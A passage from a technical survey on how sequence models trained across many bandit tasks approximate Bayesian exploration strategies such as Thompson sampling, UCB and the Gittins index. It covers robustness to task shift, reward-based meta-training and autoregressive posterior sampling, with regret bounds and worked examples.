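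Corollary 6.3 of Lee and colleagues turns this into a regret bound. The data-collecting Thompson sampler is compliant and gives every arm a positive probability after every history, so the equivalence between DPT and Thompson sampling applies. A known result for Thompson sampling on linear bandits then bounds the ideal model's Bayesian regret by $\tilde O(d\sqrt T)$, compared with $\tilde O(\sqrt{KT})$ for the sampler that ignores the structure. The second bound is $\sqrt K/d$ times the first, a factor of 1.6 in the experiment and about 16 with a thousand arms and two dimensions. With ten arms and five dimensions, the linear bound is larger, so the corollary would show no benefit.

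Correlations between arms also mattered in a study where the learner estimates the prior explicitly. In *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) simulated ten-round bandit tasks with six arms in two groups of three, where mean rewards were strongly correlated within each group. A Thompson sampler that had estimated the prior's means and covariances from 5,000 earlier tasks performed about as well as one with the true prior. A sampler that had estimated only the means levelled off at a much lower reward.

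The DPT stores this structure in its weights, so it depends on the structure staying the same. If someone renumbers the arms after training, the ideal model will apply the old correlations to the wrong arms.

### Tasks that are rare or missing in training

Corollary 6.2 of Lee and colleagues covers tasks that come from a different distribution than the training tasks. Let $C$ be the largest ratio, over all tasks, of a task's probability in use to its probability in training. Regret is never negative, so replacing the training probabilities with those in use can multiply its average by at most $C$:

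$$\int p_{\text{use}}(\tau)\,R_\tau\,d\tau\;\le\;C\int p_{\text{train}}(\tau)\,R_\tau\,d\tau.$$

Here $R_\tau$ is the ideal model's expected regret on task $\tau$. Lee and colleagues combine the inequality with a known bound for posterior sampling in problems with $S$ states, $K$ actions and $N$ episodes of $H$ steps, which gives regret of at most $\tilde O(C H^{3/2}S\sqrt{KN})$. The inequality also holds for bandits.

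Suppose that B is good in only 1% of the training tasks but in 40% of the tasks the model meets in use. The ratio is 40 for good tasks and about 0.6 for bad ones, so $C=40$, and the bound allows a fortyfold increase in Bayesian regret. Playing A gives no information, so the ideal model tries B with probability 0.01 in every round until it first plays B. In a good task, it plays A for 99 rounds on average before trying B and loses about 30 in reward. With the correct prior, it would play A for 1.5 rounds and lose 0.45. After a first success, the model still plays B only 4% of the time, and it favours B only once successes outnumber failures by four.

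Over a very long run, though, it is enough for the prior to give the true task some small probability. Simchowitz and colleagues mention the informal name for this condition, a "grain of truth".

If the good case is removed from training, B succeeds 20% of the time in every training task, and every label is A. The ideal model then gives A a probability of 1 after every history, even one with twenty successes of B in a row, because under its prior those successes can only be luck. It also never tries B, so it would not produce such a history itself. If 40% of the tasks in use have a good B, the Bayesian regret is $0.12\,T$, the same as the greedy player's. The ratio $C$ is infinite, so Corollary 6.2 gives no guarantee.

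A missing task can also produce histories that no training task could produce. Bayes' rule then divides zero by zero, and the theory does not predict what the model will do. Simchowitz and colleagues handle this case by allowing the posterior to be any distribution.

Real networks sometimes do well on tasks that the training prior rules out. Lee and colleagues trained a DPT to find a hidden goal on a 10-by-10 grid, using 80 of the squares as training goals and holding out the other 20. Under the training prior, a reward on a held-out square is impossible. Given a random player's history from a task with a held-out goal, the model averaged a return of 61.5, compared with 1.1 for the random player. If the history included a visit to the goal, the model went straight there. Presumably it had learned to go where the reward was, which is a simpler rule than recognising 80 separate squares. The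 Bayesian argument allows this outcome but doesn't predict it, because training doesn't constrain how the model responds to an impossible history.

### How much a wrong prior can cost

Simchowitz and colleagues bound the cost of a wrong prior in a way that does not involve the ratio $C$. Let $P$ be the distribution of tasks in use and $P'$ the prior of the Thompson sampler. Their total variation distance, $\mathrm{TV}(P,P')$, is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any event. Let $B$ be an upper limit on the gap between the best and worst mean reward in any task from $P$. Over $T$ rounds, the expected total reward with prior $P'$ then differs from that with the correct prior by at most

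$$2T^2\,\mathrm{TV}(P,P')\,B.$$

The proof compares the two samplers round by round. Averaged over histories, their posteriors differ by at most twice the distance between the priors. The samplers' action probabilities differ by no more than their posteriors do, since each action is the best arm in one posterior draw. Summing over $T$ rounds gives a probability of at most $2T\,\mathrm{TV}(P,P')$ that the two runs ever diverge, and a divergence reduces the total reward by at most $BT$.

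This bound remains finite when training omits some tasks. If arm B is good in 1% of the tasks in use and in none of the training tasks, the distance is 0.01 and $B=0.3$, so the bound is $0.006\,T^2$. Never trying arm B actually loses $0.003\,T$ relative to always playing the best arm. The result of Simchowitz and colleagues can therefore handle missing tasks if the shift is small, whereas Corollary 6.2 allows a large shift but requires training to cover every task.

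The loss from a wrong prior is at most $BT$ over $T$ rounds, so the bound is informative only if the distance between the priors is below $1/(2T)$, or 0.0025 for 200 rounds. The bound can't be made much sharper in general, because Simchowitz and colleagues construct priors over bandits with far more arms than rounds for which the loss is close to $\tfrac12T^2\,\mathrm{TV}(P,P')$, a quarter of the upper bound when $B=1$. The loss may be much smaller in problems with few arms.

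### Why UCB is less exposed

The usual guarantee for a UCB rule holds for every task separately, so it needs no prior. It does assume limits on what can happen, though not how often. UCB1 assumes rewards between 0 and 1, and the version of LinUCB that Lin and colleagues study sets the weight of its bonus using limits on the noise, the lengths of the actions and the length of the unknown vector.

Training a transformer to copy UCB preserves part of this advantage. Suppose again that B is bad in every training task, but the labels are now UCB1's actions. A bad B can succeed several times in a row by luck, and UCB1 then plays it more. The ideal copy does the same, so it would also exploit a good B.

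A network trained to copy the teacher has to learn this from rare examples. B succeeds in its first five trials in about 32 of 100,000 such histories, but in its first ten trials in only about one in ten million. For even rarer histories the network has to extrapolate, and Lin and colleagues stress that their guarantee for the trained model holds only under the training distribution. The teacher's insensitivity to the prior therefore doesn't fully carry over to the student.

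### A limited number of training tasks

Many trainers have a fixed set of $M$ tasks, perhaps because each one comes from a real product or a hand-built simulator. The prior then consists of $M$ separate points, and the ideal model assumes that a new problem is one of these tasks and infers which. Suppose a trainer generates all the training histories from the same four bandits, each with five arms. At least one arm is not the best in any of the four, so the ideal model never plays it. With a hundred tasks, every arm is probably the best in some of them. But as evidence accumulates, the model still settles on the training task that fits best, and that task's best arm may not be the best in the new problem.

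Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied whether trained transformers really behave like this. Their problem was prediction, with no actions to choose. Each task was a hidden vector with eight components, and the model received up to 16 noisy examples $(x_j,y_j)$ with $y_j\approx\langle w,x_j\rangle$. The training set used $M$ vectors $w^{(1)},\dots,w^{(M)}$, drawn once from a Gaussian distribution. For squared error, the ideal model predicts with a weighted average of these vectors,

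$$\hat w=\sum_{i=1}^M p_i\,w^{(i)},\qquad p_i\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\big(y_j-\langle w^{(i)},x_j\rangle\big)^2\Big),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. If the training tasks had covered the whole Gaussian distribution, the ideal model would have used ridge regression instead.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer closely matched the weighted average and did poorly on new vectors. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression and did far better on new vectors than the ideal model for its training set. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More training data per task brought the model closer to the weighted average below this threshold and closer to ridge regression above it.

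This is a problem for the Bayesian argument. The successful models had not fully minimised their training loss, and they could solve new tasks only because they departed from the ideal solution. Larger networks needed more training tasks before they could solve new ones, whereas stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduced the number needed. Both effects make sense if memorising thousands of vectors takes more capacity than learning one general rule.

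*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) finds the same shift from memorising to generalising in several kinds of prediction problem. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, diverse training can let a model generalise to regions where the training distribution has zero density, and reports similar behaviour in GPT-2 models. These results concern prediction, so we can't use them to work out how many bandits a trainer needs. Lee and colleagues' results on held-out goals suggest that 80 tasks can be enough when the general rule is simple.

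There is less evidence on decisions. *One for All* (2026) states that the conditions under which in-context reinforcement learning generalises across tasks are still poorly understood. Chen and colleagues find that trained DPTs consistently fail conditions that any posterior sampler must meet, whatever its prior, so predictions based on the training prior describe a real network only approximately.

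### New noise levels and longer runs

Two of the main papers report results on robustness that seem to conflict. When Lee and colleagues tested their DPT for five-armed bandits with noise whose standard deviation differed from the training value of 0.3, its regret after 500 rounds remained similar to that of Thompson sampling. It also did well when the rewards were 0 or 1, although it had not been trained on such rewards. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, noticed in early experiments that their transformers did not generalise well to shifted reward distributions or to longer runs, but they give no figures.

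The Bayesian argument suggests that a moderate change in noise should do limited harm. Gaussian noise can produce any reward, so every history remains possible under the training prior, and the ideal model still has a well-defined response. However, it gives the rewards too much or too little weight. Suppose the true standard deviation is 0.6, twice the training value, and the player has tried two arms ten times each, with one arm ahead by 0.2 on average. If we ignore the prior on the mean rewards, the ideal model assigns the other arm a 7% chance of being better, when the correct figure is 23%. It still explores that arm, but too rarely. Rewards of 0 or 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so they are a milder change than this one.

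*In-Context Curiosity* reports results closer to those of Lin and colleagues. Its DPTs' regret rose with the reward variance, both with exploratory training data and with long histories biased towards the best arm. Some of this increase was unavoidable, because any algorithm does worse when rewards are noisier. But the exploration term in the training loss slowed the increase, particularly with the biased data, so the standard DPT could have done better. This benefit faded at the highest variances.

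The differences in training may explain much of the disagreement. Besides varying the action frequencies, Lee and colleagues shuffled the order of each history and gave the network no information about position. This discourages the network from relying on accidental features of the data. Lin and colleagues do not say which of their models failed, so this explanation is a guess.

Test runs longer than the training histories are a separate problem. The robustness tests of Lee and colleagues do not address it, because their training histories were as long as their test runs. An exact Thompson sampler could continue for any number of rounds, because Thompson sampling has no built-in horizon. A transformer has not been trained on inputs of the new length, and if its tokens encode the round number, as those of Lin and colleagues do, the individual tokens are also unfamiliar.

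### Choosing the breadth, noise range and horizon

A broad task distribution protects against unexpected tasks but gives up some of the benefit of a specific one. For rewards of 0 or 1, the trainer can draw each arm's success probability independently and uniformly. The ideal model then performs Thompson sampling with a uniform prior, and that algorithm's regret guarantee holds for every individual task. But the model learns no relationships between arms, so it explores more than necessary if the arms are related.

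Mixing two task distributions is often a better choice. Suppose 90% of the training tasks come from the distribution the trainer expects and 10% from a much broader one. If the expectation is right, $C$ is at most $1/0.9$, so Bayesian regret is at most about 11% higher than its average in training. If the tasks in use come entirely from the broad distribution instead, $C$ is at most 10. In the two-armed example, mixing would have kept some good versions of B in training.

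A wider range also needs more tasks to fill it. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) varies the number of tasks and their spread separately, in 480 trained models. Models trained on many tasks over a wide range did well both inside and outside that range. Those trained on a narrow range did well only inside it, and those trained on few tasks over a wide range did badly even inside it. Where a simulator is available, the simplest solution is to generate a new task for every history. A trainer with a fixed set of tasks should hold some out for testing, ideally of a different kind from the rest. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trains on games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack and tests on others, such as Mastermind and Maze.

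Too much task diversity can hurt if the weights will keep changing. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) trained agents on ten task distributions in sequence. Agents kept improving at an intermediate level of diversity, but very high diversity made it harder for them to learn what was specific to each new distribution. A transformer memory did not solve this.

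The trainer can draw a new noise level for each task from the whole range that might occur. The ideal model then also infers the noise level, mostly from how much repeated rewards from the same arm vary. This is slightly less efficient than knowing the noise in advance, but it avoids the overconfidence in the example above.

The training histories should be at least as long as the longest planned run. With best-action labels, stopping early has no theoretical penalty, since the ideal output after 50 rounds is the same whether the run ends at 100 or 1,000. With a UCB teacher, the planned length can matter because the horizon can be part of the formula. UCB1's bonus is about 20% larger for a horizon of 2,000 than for one of 200, so a model trained to copy the 200-round version would explore too little in a 2,000-round run, even if it copied perfectly.

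## Training on reward instead of labels

Most of the methods so far give the model a target action for each history. An older approach uses only rewards. The trainer draws a task, lets the model play it, and uses reinforcement learning to adjust the weights to increase the total reward. Two groups introduced this method in 2016 with recurrent networks, which carry memory from round to round. Duan and colleagues called it RL², and Jane Wang and colleagues presented it in *Learning to reinforcement learn*.

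Training raises the average total reward over the task distribution, so its ideal result is the policy with the highest average, which is by definition the Bayes-optimal policy for that prior and horizon. It is less obvious how a network that never receives a posterior can learn to act as if it had one.

### How memory takes the place of a posterior

The 2019 paper on meta-learning by Ortega and colleagues begins with the simpler problem of predicting the tosses of a coin with unknown bias. At each step the network receives the last toss and its memory, and it returns a prediction and a new memory. If every bias is equally likely, the best prediction after $h$ heads and $t$ tails gives heads a probability of $(h+1)/(h+t+2)$. The memory therefore needs to hold only the two counts, and heads then tails can lead to the same memory as tails then heads. The counts are a *sufficient statistic*,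 a summary of the history that keeps everything relevant to the task. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on sequences of ten tosses and plotted its memory in two dimensions. The memory states formed nearly the same grid as the counts.

Training leads there because, as with labels, any average that the network learns over runs with the same history is an average over the posterior. Ortega and colleagues call this amortised inference, because training does the work of Bayes' rule in advance. When the network learns from reward, the relevant average is the expected future reward of each action:

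$$Q(a\mid H_{t-1})=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k\;\Big|\;H_{t-1},\,a_t=a\Big].$$

In their method, the network outputs an estimate $q_t(a)$ of this quantity for every action. After each round, training reduces the squared difference between $q_t(a_t)$ and the target $r_t+q_{t+1}(a_{t+1})$, which is the reward just received plus the network's next estimate. The network acts at random at first and gradually shifts towards the action with the highest estimate. If the estimates become exact for the final policy, and that policy always picks the action with the highest estimate, it is Bayes-optimal. $Q$ includes whatever the player will gain later from what it learns now, so this policy differs from the greedy play that gets stuck on one arm.

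Ortega and colleagues' separate recipe for Thompson sampling works like the counterfactual teaching described earlier. It needs optimal actions as labels, whereas under the reward recipe the model has to discover a good policy by itself, which they consider far more challenging.

A transformer recomputes what it needs from the full history each round instead of updating a memory. The argument still applies because it concerns only the mapping from histories to outputs. The argument also assumes that training reaches the true minimum of the loss, which Ortega and colleagues call a very strong assumption.

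### Why the horizon matters

The running example shows how a Bayes-optimal player differs from a Thompson sampler. Arm A always pays 0.5, and arm B succeeds with probability 0.8 in 40% of tasks and 0.2 in the rest. We can work backwards from the last round, assuming the best possible play after the first choice:

| Rounds left | Expected total if A comes first | Expected total if B comes first |
|---|---|---|
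| 1 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.57 |

With one round left, the player can't use any new information, so it takes A. With two rounds left, trying B lowers the expected reward in the first round by 0.06. But B succeeds 44% of the time, and a success raises its expected reward to 0.636, which is 0.136 more than A's. The expected gain in the second round is $0.44\times0.136=0.06$, so the player is indifferent. With three rounds left, the player has more time to use a success, so trying B is better.

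Thompson sampling tries B with probability 0.4 in all three cases, because its formula does not depend on the horizon. Over three rounds it earns 1.486 on average, slightly less than a player who always takes A.

The horizon also determines when to give up on B. After one failure, the Bayes-optimal player tries B again only if at least 13 rounds remain. Otherwise it plays A for the rest of the run, because playing A teaches it nothing and leaves fewer rounds to benefit from trying B. In a run of ten rounds, it abandons a good B whenever the first trial fails, which happens in 20% of the tasks where B is good. This is the right decision on average. A Thompson sampler would still play B with probability 0.143 in each following round.

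### The Gittins index

Working backwards soon becomes impractical because the number of possible combinations of successes and failures grows very fast with the number of arms. The Gittins index avoids this problem for one class of bandits. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) explains it as a comparison between an uncertain option and a sure one.

Take a single arm and a fixed payment $\lambda$ per round. The player may play the arm for as long as it likes, but once it switches to the payment, it must keep it. Rewards $t$ rounds in the future count for $\gamma^t$ as much as immediate ones, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. The arm's Gittins index is the payment at which starting with the arm and taking the payment immediately are equally good. An equivalent definition is

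$$G=\max_{\sigma}\;\frac{\mathbb E\big[\sum_{t<\sigma}\gamma^t r_t\big]}{\mathbb E\big[\sum_{t<\sigma}\gamma^t\big]},$$

where $\sigma$ ranges over all rules for deciding when to stop playing the arm, with at least one play.

With $\gamma=0.9$, arm A has an index of 0.5. Arm B has an index of 0.67 before any trial, 0.76 after one success and 0.48 after one failure. The player therefore tries B first, although its expected reward is only 0.44, and never tries it again if the first trial fails. Play never ends, but discounting gives little weight to the distant benefits of a good B. The optimal policy for discounted reward can therefore have linear undiscounted regret.

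Scully and Terenin prove that always playing the arm with the highest index maximises expected discounted reward, provided the arms are independent and each changes only when played. In a Bayesian bandit, what changes is the player's knowledge of the arm, such as the two parameters of a beta distribution. The theorem does not cover the linear bandits that LinUCB is designed for, where playing one arm gives information about others. It also does not cover a fixed number of undiscounted rounds, because the value of exploring every arm then changes as the end approaches. Scully and Terenin stress that the index often performs well even when the theorem's conditions do not hold.

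### A transformer that learns from reward alone

Petrov, Vyas and Janson (2024), in *Transformers can reinforcement learn to approximate Gittins Index*, tested whether a transformer can find this strategy without demonstrations. Their network had six layers and about half a million parameters. They trained it with a policy-gradient method, which makes actions more likely if they were followed by high rewards. Each arm gave a reward of 0 or 1, with success rates drawn independently and uniformly.

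The table shows the average undiscounted reward per run. The last two columns are versions that treat the arms symmetrically.

| Rounds | Arms | Thompson sampling | Gittins index | Plain transformer | With symmetry penalty | With symmetric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.3 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 5 | 74.7 | 78.3 | 77.8 | 78.1 | 78.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 76.7 | 82.8 | 80.7 | 83.1 | 83.5 |
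| 100 | 50 | 64.5 | 85.2 | 81.2 | 81.0 | 84.5 |

The plain transformer beat Thompson sampling in every row, by a wide margin with 50 arms. With only two rounds per arm, a player does better by settling for a good arm than by continuing to search for the best one, as Thompson sampling does. Some transformers slightly exceeded the Gittins index, which is possible because the index maximises discounted reward and the table shows undiscounted totals.

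The plain transformer fell short of the index, and Petrov and colleagues traced this to its asymmetric treatment of the arms. Because all the arms have the same prior, swapping the labels of two arms in the history should swap their probabilities in the output. Instead, the model often drifted towards favouring particular arms during training, and sudden jumps in the loss usually coincided with these biases.

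Petrov and colleagues tried two remedies. One runs the network on several relabelled copies of the history, translates the outputs back to the original labels and averages them. The other leaves the network unchanged and adds a penalty to the loss when relabelled histories give inconsistent outputs. Averaging worked in all these settings and gave the fastest and most stable training, though they had only enough computing power to test it in fewer independent runs. The penalty worked with up to ten arms but not with 50.

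The penalty's success shows that, with ten arms, the unmodified architecture could represent a strategy about as good as the index. The plain transformer therefore fell short because of its training, not its capacity.

These remedies are appropriate only if the task distribution is symmetric across the arms. In the two-armed example, they would erase the difference between A's known payoff and B's uncertain one.

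### Comparing internal states

Similar rewards do not prove that a network tracks a posterior internally. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) also examined the networks' internal states. They used LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, rather than transformers. Their study covered ten prediction tasks, with coin-like, categorical, exponential and Gaussian data, and four two-armed bandits. Each task lasted 20 steps, and they repeated the training ten times for each.

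For prediction, they summed the KL divergence between the optimal and learned predictions over each sequence. For bandits, they compared average rewards, because several policies can be equally good. On 500 test episodes per task, they found the trained networks virtually indistinguishable from the Bayes-optimal ones. Separate training runs differed early on but converged to the same behaviour.

The bandit comparison is weaker than the prediction comparison. An average reward difference doesn't show deviations that leave the reward unchanged or whose effects cancel out. The reference player also only approximates the best policy for 20 rounds. It used Gittins indices with a discount factor of 0.95, and the standard index assumes that play continues forever, in which case the rounds after the twentieth would carry 36% of the total weight.

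The internal test uses the idea of simulation from computer science. One machine simulates another if there is a map from the second machine's states to the first's that preserves outputs and transitions. Mikulik and colleagues gave both players the same inputs and reduced the trained LSTM's memory to as many dimensions as the Bayesian player's sufficient statistic, between two and four. These dimensions captured 88% to 97% of the memory's variation. They then trained a small network to translate one player's states into the other's, placed each translated state in the second player, and checked whether that player produced the same output as the first.

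Translating LSTM states into Bayesian states worked well, but the reverse often gave noticeably different outputs. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the LSTM stores more information than the task requires. For example, it may store heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads as different states, although both have the same counts. A map from the LSTM to the Bayesian player can merge these two states, but a map in the other direction can't recover both from one. Replacing the remaining dimensions of the LSTM's memory with their average values may also have contributed to the differences.

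Even untrained networks sometimes had states that could be translated accurately, probably because a large random network gives almost every history a distinct state. Being able to read the counts from a network's memory is therefore poor evidence that training put them there for a purpose. Comparing outputs provides stronger evidence because it also tests how the network uses its memory.

### How training can miss the optimum

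To explore, a model must learn both to try uncertain arms and to respond to the results. Neither skill increases reward without the other, so training on reward can get stuck in a poor solution.

A simplified model of the running example makes this precise. Suppose the model tries B in the first round with probability $x$. After a success, it plays B for the rest of the run with probability $y$, and in all other cases it plays A. Over $n$ rounds, its expected gain compared with always playing A is

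$$0.06\,x\,\big[(n-1)\,y-1\big].$$

With three rounds, trying B helps only if $y$ is above one half. If $y$ starts lower, the gradient reduces $x$. As $x$ shrinks, fewer runs include a success of B, so the gradient that would raise $y$ shrinks too. Training can end with a model that always plays A, although $x=y=1$ would be better. Longer runs lower this threshold, to 0.01 with 101 rounds, but they also make the total reward noisier and harder to learn from.

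*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes this kind of collapse into locally greedy behaviour as a known problem of RL². A variant called E-RL² runs several episodes of the same task and counts only the reward from the last, so exploring in the earlier episodes carries no penalty. This mostly prevents the collapse, but it also changes which behaviour is optimal. In the two-armed example with two rounds, the Bayes-optimal player is indifferent between the arms, while a player whose first round does not count strictly prefers to try B.

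A more common remedy is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for unpredictable actions. Petrov and colleagues started with a large bonus and reduced it to zero over the first half of training. In the simplified model, the bonus keeps $x$ away from zero long enough for $y$ to grow.

The trainer can also let a random player collect the data, so that it continues to include trials of every arm. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, did this when they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, on three-armed bandits with deep Q-learning, which estimates each action's future reward. On a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect knowledge scores 1, the model scored 0.70 and Thompson sampling scored 0.61 when tasks lasted 30 episodes on average. The model's score fell to 0.04 when the task changed after every episode, and to −0.05 when the input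 held only 32 tokens. These results fit the theory, because information has no value if the task is about to end or if the information will drop out of the input before the model can use it.

More surprisingly, Rentschler and Roberts found that the model still appeared to explore in bandits when training counted only the immediate reward. They hypothesize that the transformer's output varies with the details of its input in a way that resembles a random draw from the possible rewards, which they call pseudo-Thompson sampling. Their evidence allows simpler explanations. They measured randomness across runs with different random histories in the input, so a deterministic network that is too sensitive to irrelevant details would also look random. In addition, if the success rates had a uniform prior, even a greedy player would leave an arm after an early failure, because the untried arms would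 then look better. In a navigation task, where exploring takes several deliberate steps, counting only immediate reward lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.41.

### Rewarding the best of several tries

The ReMax objective changes what the training rewards. Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying*, score a policy $\pi$ by the best of $M$ imagined draws from it:

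$$J_M(\pi)=\mathbb E_{\mu\sim\text{posterior}}\;\mathbb E_{a_1,\dots,a_M\sim\pi}\Big[\max_{m}\mu(a_m)\Big].$$

With $M=1$, the best policy is greedy. With two or more draws, drawing the same arm twice adds nothing, so spreading the probability over several arms can be better.

In the two-armed example with $M=2$, ReMax opens with B with probability 0.4, as Thompson sampling does. The two coincide only because a good B is better than A by 0.3 and a bad B is worse by the same amount. If a good B succeeded 90% of the time, ReMax would raise the probability to 0.47. Thompson sampling would stay at 0.4, because it depends only on how likely each arm is to be the best, not on how much better it would be.

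*Regret Analysis of Retry-Based Bandits* (Tong, Komiyama and colleagues, 2026) proves that for Gaussian rewards and any fixed set of arms, the regret of ReMax grows at most like $\sqrt{(M-1)KT\log T}$, with a constant that depends on the gaps between the arms. If all the mean rewards differ, long-run regret is logarithmic, and with $M=2$ it matches the best possible rate. In the paper's experiments, larger values of $M$ did not consistently lower total regret. ReMax's main weakness is that it recovers slowly after unusually low rewards from the best arm, especially if several inferior arms look equally good. The proofs assume an exact posterior and an exact solution in every round, so the guarantees do not cover a neural network that has learned from reward.

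For neural networks, Nishimori and colleagues built the objective into PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. On a set of small Atari-style games, this version outperformed PPO with an entropy bonus. On Craftax, a larger open-ended game, it was competitive with a tuned version of PPO. In these experiments, the objective maintained exploration while the weights were still changing. It might also help reward training escape the trap described above, but the experiments did not test whether a frozen model can explore a new task from its history.

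### Choosing between labels and reward

Training on reward is the obvious choice when the trainer does not know the best action in each task. It needs only a simulator, or real tasks that the model can safely attempt many times. It also suits short runs of known length, where the horizon matters most. The comparison with 50 arms and 100 rounds shows how much reward Thompson sampling can lose in such runs, and an ideal model trained on best-action labels would lose just as much.

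Labels make learning easier because they give each round its own target, whereas training on reward requires working out how much each of many actions contributed to a total. For 100-round tasks, Petrov and colleagues used 5,000 simulated runs per update and usually 1,000 to 5,000 updates, or 5 to 25 million runs in all. Lee and colleagues used 100,000 samples to train their DPT on five-armed bandits. The settings differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap is large.

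Training on labels is also safer if the length of a run is uncertain, because Thompson sampling does not depend on the length. A model trained on reward for ten-round tasks may give up on an arm that would be worth testing again in a longer run. The trainer can reduce this problem by varying the run length. If each run ends with probability 0.1 after every round, the ideal policy is the one for a discount factor of 0.9. Both kinds of model still depend on the task distribution.

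A model trained on reward also needs a different check from one trained on labels, because its output is not a posterior. A Bayes-optimal policy can put all its probability on one action while it is still very uncertain which arm is best. For small problems, the trainer can compute the optimal action by backward induction and compare it with the model's choice at several points in a run.

A trainer with a simulator can also start with best-action labels and then continue with reward. In the two-armed example, this avoids the trap. A model that has already learned Thompson sampling plays B with probability 0.73 after a success. If it continues that way over three rounds, opening with B earns 1.51 on average and opening with A earns 1.47, so reward training pushes the first choice towards B from the start.

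## Predicting rewards and sampling from the predictions

A sequence model can instead be trained only to predict rewards, while a short program uses its predictions to choose arms. Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (first circulated as *Posterior Sampling via Autoregressive Generation*), show that this design can also produce Thompson sampling. They picture a task as a table with a row for each arm and a column for each round, where each entry is the reward that arm would give in that round. A player who could read the whole table would have no reason to explore, so the player is uncertain only about the missing entries.

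### Filling in the table

The training data are reward sequences from arms in past tasks, sometimes with a description of the arm, such as the headline of a news article. The model learns to predict each reward from the earlier rewards of the same arm, and training minimises the log loss of these predictions. In a new task the weights stay fixed, and the program repeats four steps in every round:

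1. Enter the rewards observed so far in the table.
2. For each arm, ask the model for the distribution of the next missing reward, draw a value from it, add the value to that arm's sequence, and continue until the row is full.
3. Play the arm with the highest average in the completed table.
4. Record the real reward and discard the generated ones.

Step 2 is called autoregressive generation because each generated value becomes part of the input for the next. Language models produce text the same way.

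In the two-armed example, every entry in A's row is 0.5. For B, an ideal model starts with a success probability of 0.44. If the program draws a success, the probability for the next reward rises to 0.636, and if it draws a failure, the probability falls to 0.286. Early draws therefore move a sequence's average up or down, and later draws tend to move it further in the same direction. About 40% of long sequences end with an average near 0.8, and 60% with an average near 0.2. The program therefore chooses B first 40% of the time, as Thompson sampling does. The share of high sequences also matches Thompson sampling after one real reward, at 73% after a success and 14% after a failure.

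### Why a long average is a posterior draw

These shares match the posterior because B's rewards are *exchangeable*, which means that reordering a sequence does not change its probability. A sequence with $s$ successes and $f$ failures has probability

$$0.4\times0.8^s\,0.2^f+0.6\times0.2^s\,0.8^f,$$

whatever their order. This is also the probability of the sequence if someone first chooses a good or bad B and then draws independent rewards from it. Generating the rewards one at a time gives the same distribution, although the model never chooses between a good and a bad B.

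De Finetti's theorem makes this general. In the form stated in *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025), every infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of independent, identically distributed sequences. For some hidden parameter $\theta$ with distribution $\mu$,

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n)=\int\prod_{i=1}^{n}q(y_i\mid\theta)\,d\mu(\theta).$$

Given some observed rewards, generating the rest is equivalent to drawing $\theta$ from its posterior and then drawing independent rewards from $q(\cdot\mid\theta)$. By the law of large numbers, the average of these rewards approaches the arm's mean reward under that $\theta$, so the long-run average is a posterior draw of the mean. Playing the arm with the highest draw is Thompson sampling.

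For a finite table, Cai and colleagues need only the chain rule of probability. If the model's predictions are exact, the completed table is a draw from the posterior over tables, so the program plays each arm with the posterior probability that that arm has the highest average in the true table. In a short table, an arm's average can differ from its true mean by chance. With ten arms and 500 rounds, the expected value of the largest such difference is at most 0.096.

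The program has to generate a sequence and average it, because two shortcuts fail. One is to generate a single reward per arm and play the arm with the highest. In the example, this plays B whenever the generated reward is a success. Even after learning whether B is good or bad, the player still picks the worse arm 20% of the time and loses an average of 0.06 per round forever. The other shortcut is to draw many rewards from the first prediction without feeding them back. The average of 500 such draws is close to 0.44 and has only about a 0.003 chance of exceeding 0.5, so the player is almost greedy. Cai and colleagues tested both shortcuts with the same trained model and found linear regret for the single reward and too little exploration for the independent draws. They note that several earlier papers had proposed the single-reward method and tested it on problems with almost no reward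 noise.

### An upper confidence bound from quantiles

The same generated averages can produce a UCB rule without retraining. In each round, the program completes many tables and takes a high quantile of each arm's averages as that arm's upper confidence bound. Cai and colleagues use the quantile $1-1/(t\log T)$ in round $t$, following the existing Bayes-UCB algorithm.

With $T=200$, the bound in the first round is the value that 19% of the averages exceed. Since 40% of B's averages are near 0.8, B's bound is also near 0.8 and the program plays B. If B fails, 14% of its averages are still near 0.8 and the cutoff is now the top 9%, so the program plays B again. After a second failure, only 4% are near 0.8 and the cutoff is the top 6%, so B's bound drops to about 0.2. The program plays A in rounds 3 and 4. By round 5 the cutoff has moved to the top 3.8%, which raises B's bound to near 0.8,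 and the program plays B again. Estimating a quantile this extreme takes dozens of tables per round, whereas Thompson sampling needs one.

### From prediction loss to regret

The main theoretical attraction is a regret bound that depends on the model only through its prediction loss. Let $\ell(\hat p)$ be the model's expected log loss, summed over the $T$ rewards of one arm, and let $\ell(p^*)$ be the loss of perfect predictions. Cai and colleagues prove that Bayesian regret per round is at most

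$$\sqrt{\frac{K\log K}{2T}}+\sqrt{\frac K2\big(\ell(\hat p)-\ell(p^*)\big)}.$$

They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the arms are independent draws from one distribution, and that each arm's true rewards are exchangeable, though the model's predictions need not be.

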